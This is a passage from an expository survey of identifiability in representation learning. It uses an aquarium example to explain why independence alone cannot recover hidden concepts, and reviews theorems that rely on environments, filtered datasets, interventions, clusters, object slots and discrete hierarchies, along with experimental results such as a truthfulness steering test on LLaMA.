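For example, let x₂ be the brightness of the water, which depends only on the light, so x₂ = z₂. Let x₁ be the brightness of the animal, which also increases with the size of its pale shell, so x₁ = z₁ + z₂. If the concepts are standard Gaussians, starting with x₁ gives

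u₁ = Φ((z₁ + z₂)/√2) and u₂ = Φ((z₂ − z₁)/√2).

These are the blends from the 45-degree rotation, apart from a sign and the conversion to percentiles. If we start with x₂ instead, the same recipe gives Φ(z₂) and Φ(z₁), which separate light from shell size perfectly. Both answers have independent coordinates and reproduce the data, but whether the recipe gives the correct one depends on the order in which someone listed the measurements.

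The first coordinate is always a rescaled observed variable. Independence alone would therefore allow any observed variable to count as one of the hidden components, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

The recipe needs as many measurements as concepts, but false solutions also exist when there are more measurements, as in a photograph, which has far more pixels than concepts. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) obtains them by rotating the hidden concepts and then applying the Darmois construction to the result.

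Replacing independence with another fixed assumption about how the concepts are distributed doesn't help either. The construction also turns correlated variables into independent ones, so we can take any smooth distribution, convert it to independent Gaussians, rotate them and convert back. Gresele and colleagues note that no such assumption is enough by itself when the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

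### The impossibility theorem and a large experiment

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned these ideas into a theorem about disentanglement. Let z be a list of at least two independent concepts with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions h such that

- h(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
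- ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

The second condition means that changing any one concept changes every coordinate of h(z). The proof converts the concepts to Gaussians, multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, and converts back. Infinitely many such matrices exist, and each gives a different h.

Suppose a method finds a representation that perfectly separates the concepts in z. Some other model generates the same data from h(z), and the representation is completely entangled relative to that model. Because the data are the same, the method returns the same representation under both models, so it must fail to separate the concepts of at least one.

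More data would not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple rule, such as copying the labels of the nearest examples, approaches the right answer as the data grow.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods in practice, all of them kinds of variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A penalty keeps the numbers close to a chosen distribution, usually independent Gaussians, and each of the six methods adds or adjusts penalties to encourage disentanglement. The team trained 12,600 models, running every method at six penalty strengths on seven sets of simple images, such as drawings of shapes, with 50 random seeds for each combination. Because the factors behind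 the images were known, the team could measure how well each model had separated them.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in these disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed.

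Real applications provide no known factors to score against, so the team looked for a substitute among quantities that can be computed without labels, including reconstruction error and how close the learned coordinates were to being independent. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some datasets, but the team found no consistent pattern.

They also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on labelled data and reusing them elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7 per cent of the time when the dataset and the measure of disentanglement stayed the same. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure changed as well, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

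We would expect this result if many solutions fit equally well and chance determines which one training reaches. The experiment does not prove that explanation, because training can also stop at imperfect solutions. The images were also toy-like, all the models used the same basic architecture, and the team fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so better settings may exist. Whatever caused the result, a researcher with these methods and no labels could not reliably tell a good run from a bad one.

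An encoder gives each coordinate an average value and some random noise. As the penalty grew, most of the methods made the noisy values less correlated, but the averages, which researchers normally use as the representation, usually became more correlated.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that finds the right concepts for arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that a method may still succeed on real data. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit if the method has a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The preference has to match the data, because a method that prefers the wrong kind of solution would find the wrong concepts just as consistently. The 2020 commentary also says that some models may naturally settle on the right solution.

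There is some reason to hope for this, because the false solutions look contrived. In the blended model of the photographs, the mixing function contains F, the distribution of the concepts. Suppose the aquarium starts opening at night, and dim photographs become more common. In the true model, only the distribution of light changes, not the optics. In the blended model, the mixing function would also have to change to keep the concepts independent. Gresele and colleagues call such solutions "non-generic" and argue that they should violate the principle that the parts of a causal process carry no information about each other.

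Turning this intuition into a condition that works is harder. One existing condition requires the likelihood of each value of the cause to be unrelated to how much the mechanism stretches space at that value. Gresele and colleagues prove that this condition does not rule out the false solutions, because the Darmois construction always produces uniform concepts. All values of a uniform concept are equally likely, so their likelihood cannot vary with the stretching. Other restrictions on the mixing function exclude many of the false solutions, and extra information, such as labels or the order of frames in a video, can too.

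### Different objects called "concepts"

So far we have treated a concept as one number in a list, but this is only one of several definitions, and the choice determines whether a rotation matters. If "shell size" and "light" are separate coordinates, a 45-degree rotation mixes them, so neither new coordinate represents either concept alone. The same rotation changes nothing if the concept is the whole plane that the two coordinates span. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that factor analysis does not necessarily lack a unique answer when we only need to find the right subspace.

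Joshi and colleagues use a definition of the second kind. They define a feature as a subspace of a model's representation, and treat whether it means anything to a person as a separate question for experiments. They note that other researchers count something as a feature only if people can interpret it.

| A concept is | In the aquarium photographs | Changes that usually count as harmless |
|---|---|---|
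| a coordinate | shell size, as one number | reordering; rescaling each coordinate |
| a subspace | a plane of activations that varies with shell size and colour | any invertible map within the plane |
| an object slot | all the numbers that describe one turtle | reordering the slots; an invertible map within each |
| a discrete variable | the species: green turtle, loggerhead or shark | renaming the categories |
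| a dictionary direction | one of thousands of atoms, with zero weight on most images | reordering; rescaling each atom |

These differences affect what a model can describe and what a theorem can guarantee. A photograph of two turtles has two shell sizes, so a model with a single "shell size" coordinate cannot describe it. A model with object slots can, because each turtle gets its own slot. But a theorem that guarantees the right slots may leave size and colour mixed together within each one, and even if the coordinates are guaranteed to be right, we still don't know which of them belong to the same turtle.

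The assumptions of different theorems are sometimes incompatible. In the version of linear ICA that Squires and Ravikumar analyse, the concept values have a density spread over the whole space, so exact zeros practically never occur. In their version of dictionary learning, the theory closest to SAEs, at most s of the d concepts are non-zero in any example. With three concepts and s = 2, all the values lie on three planes, which have no volume. No distribution can satisfy both assumptions, so the two theorems never apply to the same list of concepts.

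### A common framework

Squires and Ravikumar propose a framework in which only the choice of concept space varies. The concept space can be a set of real coordinates, sparse lists or categories. A model consists of a concept generator Q, which is a probability distribution over concept values, and a mixing kernel K, which gives the probability of each observation given those values. They write the theory for network activations, but it applies equally to photographs.

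Together the two parts determine the distribution of the data, and Bayes' rule turns them into a concept extractor, which gives the probability of each concept value for a given observation. In their example of how this can go wrong, the time-of-day and lamp models described earlier fit the same data. But for a dark photograph, the time-of-day extractor gives day and night equal probability, while the lamp extractor gives "lamp off" a probability of 1.

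These two models are related. If the lamp is on for two thirds of the daytime photographs and never at night, and it alone determines brightness, then the time-of-day model is the lamp model with an extra random step in front. Squires and Ravikumar call the time-of-day model "Blackwell coarser", after the statistician David Blackwell, who studied when one experiment is a noisier version of another. The lamp's daytime variation counts as noise in the mixing in the coarser model and as variation in the concepts in the lamp model.

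Models that fit the same data need not be related even in this way. Suppose a faulty lamp is on half the time, and a photograph is bright in three quarters of cases when the lamp is on and one quarter when it is off, so half the photographs are still bright. Writing the time-of-day model as a noisy version of this one would require a probability of −1/2, and the reverse would also require a negative probability. The fact that two models fit the same data therefore implies nothing about how their concepts correspond.

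Blackwell reducibility is a condition on the mixing that prevents this. It requires every model in the class to produce observations in two steps. The model first applies a one-to-one function to its concepts to get an intermediate quantity. A random process B, which is the same for all the models, then turns that quantity into an observation. B may add noise, but different input distributions must always produce different output distributions.

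The simplest case is mixing without noise, where B does nothing. Another is a mixing function followed by Gaussian noise of a fixed, known size. The time-of-day and lamp models fail the condition. One has concept probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the other has probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. Relabelling the concepts cannot make these probabilities match, so if both models used the same B, two different inputs would produce the same data.

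When the condition holds, two models that fit the same data must feed the same distribution into B, so an invertible function τ translates the concepts of one model into those of the other. (The full result also requires some continuity, and the concept distributions must all cover the same space.) The remaining question is which translations the assumptions allow.

The intersection theorem gives a condition for identifiability using two sets of transformations τ of the concepts. The first set contains every τ that turns one allowed distribution of concepts into another. The second contains every τ that the mixing can absorb, meaning that applying τ and then some allowed mixing rule gives the same observations as applying another allowed mixing rule alone. If every τ that belongs to both sets is harmless, the concepts are identifiable up to those harmless changes.

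The proof is short. If two models fit the same data, some τ relates them, and τ belongs to both sets because both models satisfy the assumptions. Conversely, if τ meets both requirements for a particular model, it gives a second model that fits the same data.

This explains the earlier failure of nonlinear ICA. If the mixing can be any invertible function, it can absorb any invertible τ. If we assume only that the concepts are independent, the map that converts them to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back is also in the other set, and it is not harmless.

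### Linear ICA step by step

Linear ICA shows how the theorem works when the assumptions are strong enough. Suppose there are d concepts, each with variance 1, and the observations are x = Gz, where z is the list of concepts and G is a matrix that maps different concept lists to different observations.

Assuming that the mixing is linear rules out every nonlinear translation between concepts. If two linear models fit the same data, the translation between their concepts is τ(z) = Tz for some invertible matrix T.

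Next, we assume that the concepts are independent with variance 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. Multiplying the concepts by T changes this to TTᵀ. The translated concepts must satisfy the same assumptions, so TTᵀ = I, which means that T is a rotation or reflection. These assumptions cannot narrow the set further, because every such T satisfies them when the concepts are Gaussian.

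The last assumption is that at most one concept is Gaussian. Squires and Ravikumar use it with a theorem by Georges Darmois. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. After a 45-degree rotation, u₁ and u₂ each contain both shell size and light level. If u₁ and u₂ were independent, both concepts would have to be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption.

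The same argument works for any number of concepts. If an orthogonal matrix does more than reorder the concepts and flip their signs, at least two concepts must each appear in more than one of the new coordinates. Both would have to be Gaussian, but the assumption allows only one Gaussian concept.

The surviving translations reorder the concepts and may reverse their signs. Squires and Ravikumar mistakenly state that only reordering survives. Replacing z₁ with −z₁ preserves independence, variance, linearity and non-Gaussianity. The error matters little, because a coordinate that increases as the shell gets smaller still isolates shell size.

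### Two unique answers to the same data

Squires and Ravikumar apply the same argument to dictionary learning and to mixtures of Gaussians, where the hidden concept is a category. This is progress in organising the field, because a researcher with new assumptions no longer needs a new style of proof and can focus on working out two sets.

Even with this framework, the difficult mathematics often remains. For mixtures of Gaussians, the last step takes one line, but one must first show that the mixing is Blackwell reducible, which Squires and Ravikumar describe as the essence of the classical results. Each theorem also still applies only to its own concept space, so a proof about categories implies nothing about dictionary directions.

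The more serious limitation is that a class of models can be identifiable and wrong. Suppose the observations are the true concepts, x = z, and the concepts are independent and not Gaussian. Let a be the map that converts the concepts to Gaussian variables, rotates them by 45 degrees and converts them back. One researcher assumes that the concepts mix linearly, while another assumes that the linear mixture then passes through the fixed function a⁻¹.

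Both classes are identifiable, the second because applying a to the data undoes the fixed function and leaves an ordinary linear ICA problem. Each researcher therefore has a proof that the answer is unique up to order, sign and scale, and each can fit the data perfectly. But the first researcher recovers z, while the second recovers a(z), in which every coordinate blends both concepts.

Most people would reject the second class as contrived, perhaps rightly, but they would be relying on a belief about how the world produces data that is not part of the theorem. Squires and Ravikumar assume that the true distribution belongs to the class, and they list the case where no model in the class fits the data as an open problem. In this example both classes fit, so even a perfect fit would not show which one is correct. New data might, because if the distribution of light changed, a(z) would in general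 no longer have independent coordinates, and the second researcher's model would stop fitting.

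## Which assumptions make concepts recoverable?

Many identifiability theorems assume datasets from several environments, such as day and night, in which the concepts have different distributions but the mixing function stays the same. Comparing these datasets exposes blended concepts. Other theorems need only one dataset but restrict how the concepts produce the pixels.

### Side information that shifts the concepts

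*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* assumes that we observe something alongside each photograph, such as the hour it was taken. Within each hour the concepts must be independent, and their distributions must change from hour to hour.

The comparison works because the mixing function cancels. The density of photographs at x equals the density of concepts at z, divided by a factor for how much f stretches space at that point. Nobody knows this factor, but it is the same at every hour, so it disappears from a ratio:

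log pₑ(x) − log p₀(x) = log pₑ(z) − log p₀(z),

where p₀ is the density at a reference hour and pₑ the density at another. With enough photographs we could estimate the left-hand side, so every model that fits the data has to agree on the right-hand side.

Suppose there are two concepts, each is Gaussian within an hour, and both its mean and its variance depend on the hour. The right-hand side is then

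α₁z₁² + β₁z₁ + α₂z₂² + β₂z₂ + constant,

with different coefficients for each hour. If another model with concepts ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ fits the same data, its expression has the same form and the same value for every photograph. Four sufficiently different ratios, which take five hours, let us solve for ẑ₁ and for ẑ₁² in terms of z₁ and z₂. Both solutions have degree at most two. So ẑ₁ must be linear, since otherwise its square would have degree four. It also can't contain both z₁ and z₂, because its square would then contain the product z₁z₂, which appears nowhere in the equations. Each learned concept therefore depends on exactly one true concept.

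The theorem requires nk + 1 environments, where n is the number of concepts and k is the number of statistics that describe how each concept's distribution changes. With two statistics per concept, there are 2n quantities to solve for, so it requires 2n + 1 environments. The environments also have to differ in independent ways, so adding near-copies of an existing environment does not help.

The result fails if only the averages change. Suppose evening photographs are dimmer on average than noon photographs but vary just as much in brightness, and shell size also changes only in its average. The squared terms then cancel, leaving only linear terms. The 45-degree rotation again produces independent Gaussians, so the rotated model fits the data from every hour, however many hours we collect. The result also fails if the mixing function changes between environments, for example because photographers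 use a flash at night.

### Filtering for a few concepts

A thousand factors might affect an aquarium photograph, and a theorem that requires two environments for each factor is hard to use. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the few concepts that someone cares about, and leave the rest of the model undetermined.

The model is again x = f(z), where z has d_z coordinates and f must be differentiable and one-to-one. The concepts can have any distribution with a density, so they may be correlated.

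A concept is a linear map A, which turns z into a shorter list of numbers. A photograph satisfies the concept with valuation b if Az = b. When the list has one number, Rajendran and colleagues call the concept an atom. An atom is a direction a, and its value for a photograph is the weighted sum ⟨a,z⟩ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … . If a measures light, b might be 2 for a bright photograph. The concept "large turtle in bright light" combines two atoms.

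The data consist of a base dataset and several concept-conditional datasets. To make one of these, someone goes through the base photographs and keeps those whose light level looks like b. This judgement is noisy, so the chance of keeping a photograph depends on how far its true light level is from b. By Bayes' rule, the density of the filtered dataset is

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − ⟨a,z⟩),

where p is the base density and q is the density of the noise. A filter on several atoms has one factor q for each.

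The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, with variance s². Taking logarithms gives

log p_b(z) − log p(z) = −(b − ⟨a,z⟩)²/(2s²) + constant.

The base distribution has dropped out, which is why it can be arbitrary. Now compare two datasets filtered for different light levels, b and b′. Both expressions contain the same term in ⟨a,z⟩², so subtracting one from the other leaves

log p_b(z) − log p_b′(z) = (b − b′)⟨a,z⟩/s² + constant.

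This log-ratio is linear in the light level. With s = 1, b = 2 and b′ = 0, it rises by 2 for every extra unit of light, whatever the shell looks like. The mixing function cancels as before, so we can estimate the same ratio from the photographs and use it to recover each photograph's light level, up to a choice of unit and zero point.

### Why n + 2 datasets are enough

Rajendran and colleagues need only n + 1 filtered datasets and the base dataset to recover n concepts, because one filter can involve several concepts. Using two filtered datasets per concept would require 2n, and we would have to know which ones belonged to the same concept.

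Let t₁ be shell size and t₂ light level, with s = 1. Suppose we filter once for t₁ near 0, once for t₂ near 0, and once for both near 1. Subtracting the log-density of each filtered dataset from that of the base gives, apart from constants,

- g₁ = t₁²/2
- g₂ = t₂²/2
- g₃ = (t₁ − 1)²/2 + (t₂ − 1)²/2.

We can determine the constants because the smallest value of each expression is zero. From g₁ and g₂ we get the size of each concept value but not its sign. The squares cancel in g₁ + g₂ − g₃, which equals t₁ + t₂ − 1, so we also know the sum t₁ + t₂. If the squares are 9 and 1 and the sum is 4, then t₁ must be 3 and t₂ must be 1. The signs remain ambiguous only when one of the values is zero or the two add up to zero, and continuity settles these cases. Four datasets are therefore enough to recover two concepts, whereas the argument from the previous theorem would need five.

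The general proof is similar. With n + 1 equations and only n squares, some combination of the equations cancels every square and leaves a weighted sum of the concept values. Other combinations isolate each square. Differentiating these relations then shows that any two models that fit the data must agree.

Two diversity conditions make this possible. Let M be a matrix with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each atom. Each entry is 1/s² if the dataset filters on the atom, and 0 otherwise. Let B be M with each non-zero entry multiplied by the valuation b.

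- M must have rank n, and there must be a vector v such that vᵀM = 0 and vᵀB has no zero entries.
- For every pair of atoms i and j, some dataset must filter on i but not on j.

In the example, v = (1, 1, −1), which gives vᵀB = (−1, −1). Such a v can exist only with at least n + 1 filtered datasets. With exactly n + 1, the first condition holds with probability 1 if any n rows of M are linearly independent and the valuations are random draws from a continuous distribution. Rajendran and colleagues expect that n + 1 datasets in total might be enough under suitable assumptions, so n + 2 is not a proven minimum.

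If we add up the log-ratios for a group of datasets, the photographs that minimise the sum form a surface. Each concept that appears in at least one of the datasets' filters lowers the dimension of this surface by one. Comparing the dimensions for different groups shows which datasets share a concept, so nobody has to supply the list of filters.

The theorem guarantees that if two models fit all the datasets, their concept values are related by

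Ã f̃⁻¹(x) = ΛPA(f⁻¹(x) + w),

where the tildes mark the second model, P reorders the atoms, Λ rescales each one and w is a shift. This is slightly stronger than the element-wise grade, because the rescaling has to be linear. The direction a itself stays undetermined. We could stretch the latent space and adjust a to compensate, and ⟨a,z⟩ would not change for any photograph.

Rajendran and colleagues give the example of a process with 1,000 latent dimensions, where someone wants to recover only five. Seven datasets are enough to recover those, compared with about 1,000 for methods that recover the whole model, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the other 995 dimensions.

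### Where filtering fails

Suppose every filter selects for shell size and light together. The squares then appear only as t₁² + t₂², which a rotation does not change. A model with the two concepts rotated by 45 degrees, and the valuations rotated to match, therefore fits all of these datasets. More datasets of this kind would not help, but one filtered on light alone would.

Real filters may not have the required form either. Someone who collects "bright" photographs probably keeps everything above some brightness threshold, whereas the theorem assumes they keep photographs close to a particular brightness. They may also prefer sharp photographs without noticing, in which case the recovered concept would combine brightness with sharpness.

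The assumption that concepts are linear is less restrictive than it sounds. Because f can be almost any function, we can often choose latent coordinates in which a few given concepts are linear. Recoverability depends more on the Gaussian filter, because it fixes the scale on which the squares cancel.

### Tests on synthetic data and a language model

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with two to four concepts and three to eight latent dimensions. They trained a network to tell each filtered dataset from the base dataset, using a final layer with the same quadratic form as the log-ratio. They scored the learned concepts with R², the share of variation explained, and with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between true and learned factors after the best one-to-one matching.

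| Concepts | Latent dimensions | Mixing | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 | nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | linear | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | nonlinear | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | linear | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8 | nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With unlimited data and perfect training, the MCC should be 1. The results come fairly close, although the problems are small and the data satisfy the assumptions by construction. With three or four concepts, R² stays high while the MCC falls to between 0.86 and 0.92. This suggests the network learned the right information but did not completely separate the concepts.

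The team also applied the framework to truthfulness in LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They started from Inference-Time Intervention, an existing steering technique. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between true and false answers to the same questions. If truth is a single direction a, each difference contains a step along a plus variation in other directions. With varied pairs, the other variation should average out, leaving a vector parallel to a. But if the true answers are also more cautious than the false ones, caution will not average out, and the vector will contain both truth and caution.

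Rajendran and colleagues modified the technique to give more weight to pairs that resemble the current question, which turns the steering vector into a "steering matrix". They measured accuracy on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They also measured the model's loss on ordinary text, which rises if steering damages the model's other abilities.

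| Method | Accuracy (%) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 25.7 | 2.16 |
| random direction | 25.8 | 2.19 |
| average difference | 28.8 | 2.41 |
| steering matrix | 29.5 | 2.61 |

The steering matrix scored 0.7 points higher than the plain average, or about six questions out of 817, but it disturbed the model more. Rajendran and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

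The steering experiment by Rajendran and colleagues does not test the theorem, because they assume that pre-training has already produced a representation in which truth is linear. Whether next-token prediction guarantees this is a separate question. The framework also does not clearly predict the gain from weighting. If truth were one direction, any weighted average of the differences should steer in about the same way, as Rajendran and colleagues point out. The gain might mean that the best direction varies between questions.

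### Interventions on hidden causes

Filtering changes which photographs we keep, whereas an intervention changes the process that produces them. Theorists use interventions when the concepts cause one another. Suppose depth affects light. A *hard* intervention removes this effect, for example by covering the tank and using a lamp. A *soft* intervention changes the effect without removing it, as when the water becomes murkier.

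Soft interventions leave an ambiguity that more data cannot remove. Let light be a function of depth plus independent noise,

light = h(depth) + noise,

and define a new variable by adding any function k of depth to light. The new variable equals h(depth) + k(depth) + noise, so it has the same form. Murkier water changes h, but the form stays the same, and the new variable is as good a candidate as light. A hard intervention would expose it, because true light would become independent of depth and the new variable would not.

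*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) works out how much we can recover without hard interventions. They note that biologists often have only soft ones, such as reducing a gene's activity with RNA interference. Their theorem allows several causes to change at once and doesn't require knowing which ones. Most of the earlier results they compare it with need more restrictive interventions or a linear mixing function, or recover less of the causal graph.

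For causes with additive Gaussian noise, their method can recover the whole graph, including the direction of each arrow. It uses an asymmetry in the log-density. For depth and light, the part that involves light is

−(light − h(depth))²/(2σ²).

The curvature with respect to light is −1/σ² everywhere. If h is nonlinear, the curvature with respect to depth varies, so we can tell whether light or depth is the effect.

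Each cause is recovered up to mixing with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes of it that also directly affect everything it affects. Light affects nothing else in this example, so it may stay mixed with depth. Suppose light also affects algae, but depth does not affect algae directly. The theorem then rules out replacing light with light plus k(depth), because that would add an arrow from depth to algae that is not in the true graph.

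The trade-off is that more environments are needed. For depth and light alone, the conditions require eight, compared with five for two independent Gaussian concepts. The environments must also change the mechanisms in sufficiently varied ways, a condition that involves derivatives of the log-density up to the third. It is hard to see how anyone could check this for causes they cannot observe.

Far fewer environments are needed if the observed variables have a causal order. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) assumes that each measurement depends only on its own hidden source and on the sources of measurements earlier in the order. Two sufficiently different auxiliary environments, plus the original data, are then enough to recover every source element-wise, however many there are. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) similarly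 shows that two environments are enough to find the causal graph when the noise is Gaussian. These results suit measurements that can affect one another, such as depth, light and algae, but not photographs, because pixels do not cause one another.

### Environments without labels

An earlier paper by Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, proves identifiability without recorded side information for a particular kind of model. In this model, the concepts form several Gaussian clusters, and nobody records which cluster a photograph belongs to. The mixing function is an invertible neural network with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, so it is piecewise linear. The concepts are then identifiable up to a linear map, and under slightly stronger assumptions up to order, scale and shift.

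*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) extends this approach to mixing functions that jump between pieces or give the same observation for several concept values. Each cluster acts as an unlabelled environment. One of the main conditions is that no linear map except the identity, with or without a shift, maps the set of clusters to itself. Two clusters are usually enough to satisfy it, however many concepts there are, whereas the method with recorded side information needs more than 2n environments for n Gaussian concepts.

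An example with two concepts shows why. Suppose day photographs form one cluster and night photographs another, with the axes scaled so that the day cluster is round. A map that preserves the day cluster can only rotate it about its centre or reflect it in a line through its centre. If the night cluster is an ellipse, only flips along its axes preserve its shape. These flips move its centre unless one of its axes, when extended, passes through the centre of the day cluster. So in general, the only map that preserves both clusters is the one that changes nothing. But if both clusters are round and equally wide, a reflection in the line through their centres preserves them both, and the condition fails.

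Wu needs two other conditions in place of the missing labels. Different combinations of a cluster and a linear piece must never produce the same Gaussian in the observations. Each piece must also have a boundary in the observations where only that piece starts or stops contributing. The first condition holds for almost all parameter values, but whether the second holds depends on the shape of the pieces.

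The theorem recovers the concepts only up to one linear map and a shift, so the recovered coordinates may still mix shell size with light. Separating them requires the concepts to be independent within each cluster. If several concept values give the same photograph, the theorem still determines the mixing function, but no method could tell which value produced the photograph. Wu also states the theorem for observations with as many coordinates as there are concepts, but photographs have far more.

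### One object per pixel

A restriction on the mixing function can replace assumptions about how the concepts are distributed. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, model a scene as several objects, each described by a slot of M numbers. They make two assumptions about how the slots produce the image:

- Compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one slot, although which slot can change as the objects move.
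- Irreducibility: the pixels of one object cannot be split into two parts that share no information.

The measure of information here is the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the slots. Roughly, this is the number of properties we can work out from small changes in those pixels. Suppose each turtle varies in size, position and colour. We might work out all three from the shell pixels and two from the head pixels. Using both sets of pixels still gives us only three, because the shell and head share information. Irreducibility requires such an overlap for every way of dividing the turtle.

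Suppose a learned model has two slots of three numbers each for two turtles, and it assigns each pixel to one slot. If we count the properties visible in each half of a turtle separately, the total is more than three. Putting half of each turtle in each slot would therefore take more than six numbers, but the model has only six. A model that reconstructs every image must keep each turtle in one slot. The proof does not use probabilities, so the turtles can be correlated in any way.

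The result is block-wise, with one block for each object.

To test this, Brady and colleagues measured how far a model departs from compositionality. For every pixel and every pair of slots, they multiply the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to the other, then add up the products. The total is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots. They trained 180 models on synthetic data with two, three or five slots. Models with both a low reconstruction error and a low total recovered the true slots well, and models with a high total did worse.

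They then examined three existing kinds of object-centred model, including one whose decoder adds up separate contributions from the slots, on images of two to four simple shapes. Slot recovery again tended to improve as the two quantities fell. These models had 16 numbers per slot for objects with only five properties, so the result supports the theory beyond its exact assumptions. With this extra capacity, however, the slots also appeared to store information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. This risk is expected, because the counting argument holds only when the slots have no spare capacity.

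The theorem would be hard to apply to scenes where one pixel depends on two objects. In an aquarium, this happens when the glass reflects something, when the water or a jellyfish is translucent, and along the border where one turtle swims in front of another. Brady and colleagues list translucency, reflection and occlusion among the limits of their theory.

### Discrete concepts in a hierarchy

Many concepts are categories, such as the type of shell. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the image as x = g(d, c), where d lists the discrete concepts and c contains continuous ones such as lighting and angle. It uses neither labels nor environments.

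Suppose we fix the discrete concepts and vary the lighting and angle. Since c varies without gaps and g is continuous, the images form one connected sheet. Another setting of the discrete concepts gives another sheet, and because g is invertible, the sheets never meet. A model that split one sheet between two discrete settings would have to break this continuity. We can therefore tell from the data which images share a discrete setting.

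However, this only gives the combined setting. If there are six sheets, the images might have one concept with six values or two concepts with two and three values. Kong and colleagues point out that merging two concepts into one leaves the distribution of images unchanged. To rule out merging, they require that the model split concepts wherever it can and that no concept affgect only a subset of the pixels that another affects. For example, if shell type affects the turtle and scenery affects the background, there are two kinds of turtle region, three kinds of background and six kinds of whole image, which points to two concepts. The theorem shows that each concept can be recovered, up to the order of the concepts and a renaming of their values.

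Further conditions on the graph make it possible to recover higher-level concepts that explain why the lower-level ones occur together. For instance, "species" might explain why certain shells and flippers occur together. Kong and colleagues allow several high-level concepts to affect the same low-level one, which is impossible in a tree.

Some of these conditions fail in ordinary cases. One fails when barnacles grow only on the shell, because they then affect a subset of the pixels that shell type affects. The theorem also requires every combination of discrete values to have a positive probability, including combinations of high-level and low-level concepts. If "species" and "has a shell" are both concepts, the theorem applies only if some sharks have shells. It also doesn't identify the continuous concepts.

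In *Learning Vision and Language Concepts for Controllable Image Generation*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove element-wise recovery for concepts in text and images together, with both discrete and continuous data. Their image generator uses sparse connections between textual and visual concepts, and they report better control over generated images than with existing methods. Comparing classes is another way to avoid assuming a particular distribution.

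### The assumptions side by side

In this table, n is the number of concepts to recover. "Nothing" in the last column means element-wise recovery.

| Assumption | Data needed | What is recovered | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded side information changes the mean and variance of independent Gaussian concepts (*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*) | 2n + 1 environments | every concept | nothing; rotations remain if only the means change |
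| Gaussian filters select for linear concepts (Rajendran and colleagues) | a base dataset and n + 1 filtered ones | the value of each chosen concept, up to unit and zero point | everything outside the chosen concepts |
| Unknown interventions act on causes with additive Gaussian noise (Ng and colleagues) | many environments; eight for two linked causes | the causal graph and each cause | a cause with its surrounding parents |
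| The observed variables have a causal order (*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*) | the original data and two auxiliary environments | every hidden source | nothing |
| Concepts form Gaussian clusters and the mixing function has linear pieces (Wu) | one unlabelled dataset, usually with at least two clusters | all concepts together, up to one linear map and a shift | any concepts, unless they are independent within each cluster |
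| Each pixel depends on one object (Brady and colleagues) | one unlabelled dataset | one slot per object | the properties within an object |
| Discrete concepts affect different parts of the image (Kong and colleagues) | one unlabelled dataset | each discrete concept, up to renaming its values | the continuous concepts |

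## Can comparing classes recover concepts without parametric assumptions?

Many of the guarantees so far depend on a specific mathematical form, such as Gaussian filters or a piecewise linear mixing function. Zheng and colleagues, who supplied the aquarium example, argue that concept learning "still lacks general theoretical support". They propose replacing such parametric assumptions with comparisons between classes. An infant who meets a cat and a dog can pick out meowing and barking, because each occurs in only one of the animals. This comparison cannot separate "furry" from "four-legged", because both animals have both traits.

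### Linking classes to concepts

The model is again x = f(z), with a smooth and invertible mixing function, but each photograph now has a class label. Zheng and colleagues distinguish class-dependent concepts, such as "shell", whose distribution changes with the animal, from background concepts, such as "lighting", whose distribution is the same for every animal.

A binary matrix M records which classes affect which of the class-dependent concepts. For the sharks and turtles it is:

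| | Shark | Turtle |
|---|---|---|
| predator | 1 | 0 |
| sleek body | 1 | 0 |
| ocean | 1 | 1 |
| shell | 0 | 1 |

The learner sees the photographs and their labels but not M. Within each class, the concepts must be independent of each other:

p(z | c) = p(z₁ | M₁ ⊙ c) · p(z₂ | M₂ ⊙ c) · … · p.

Here c is a list with one variable per class, and M₁ ⊙ c keeps only the variables that have a 1 in the row for concept 1.

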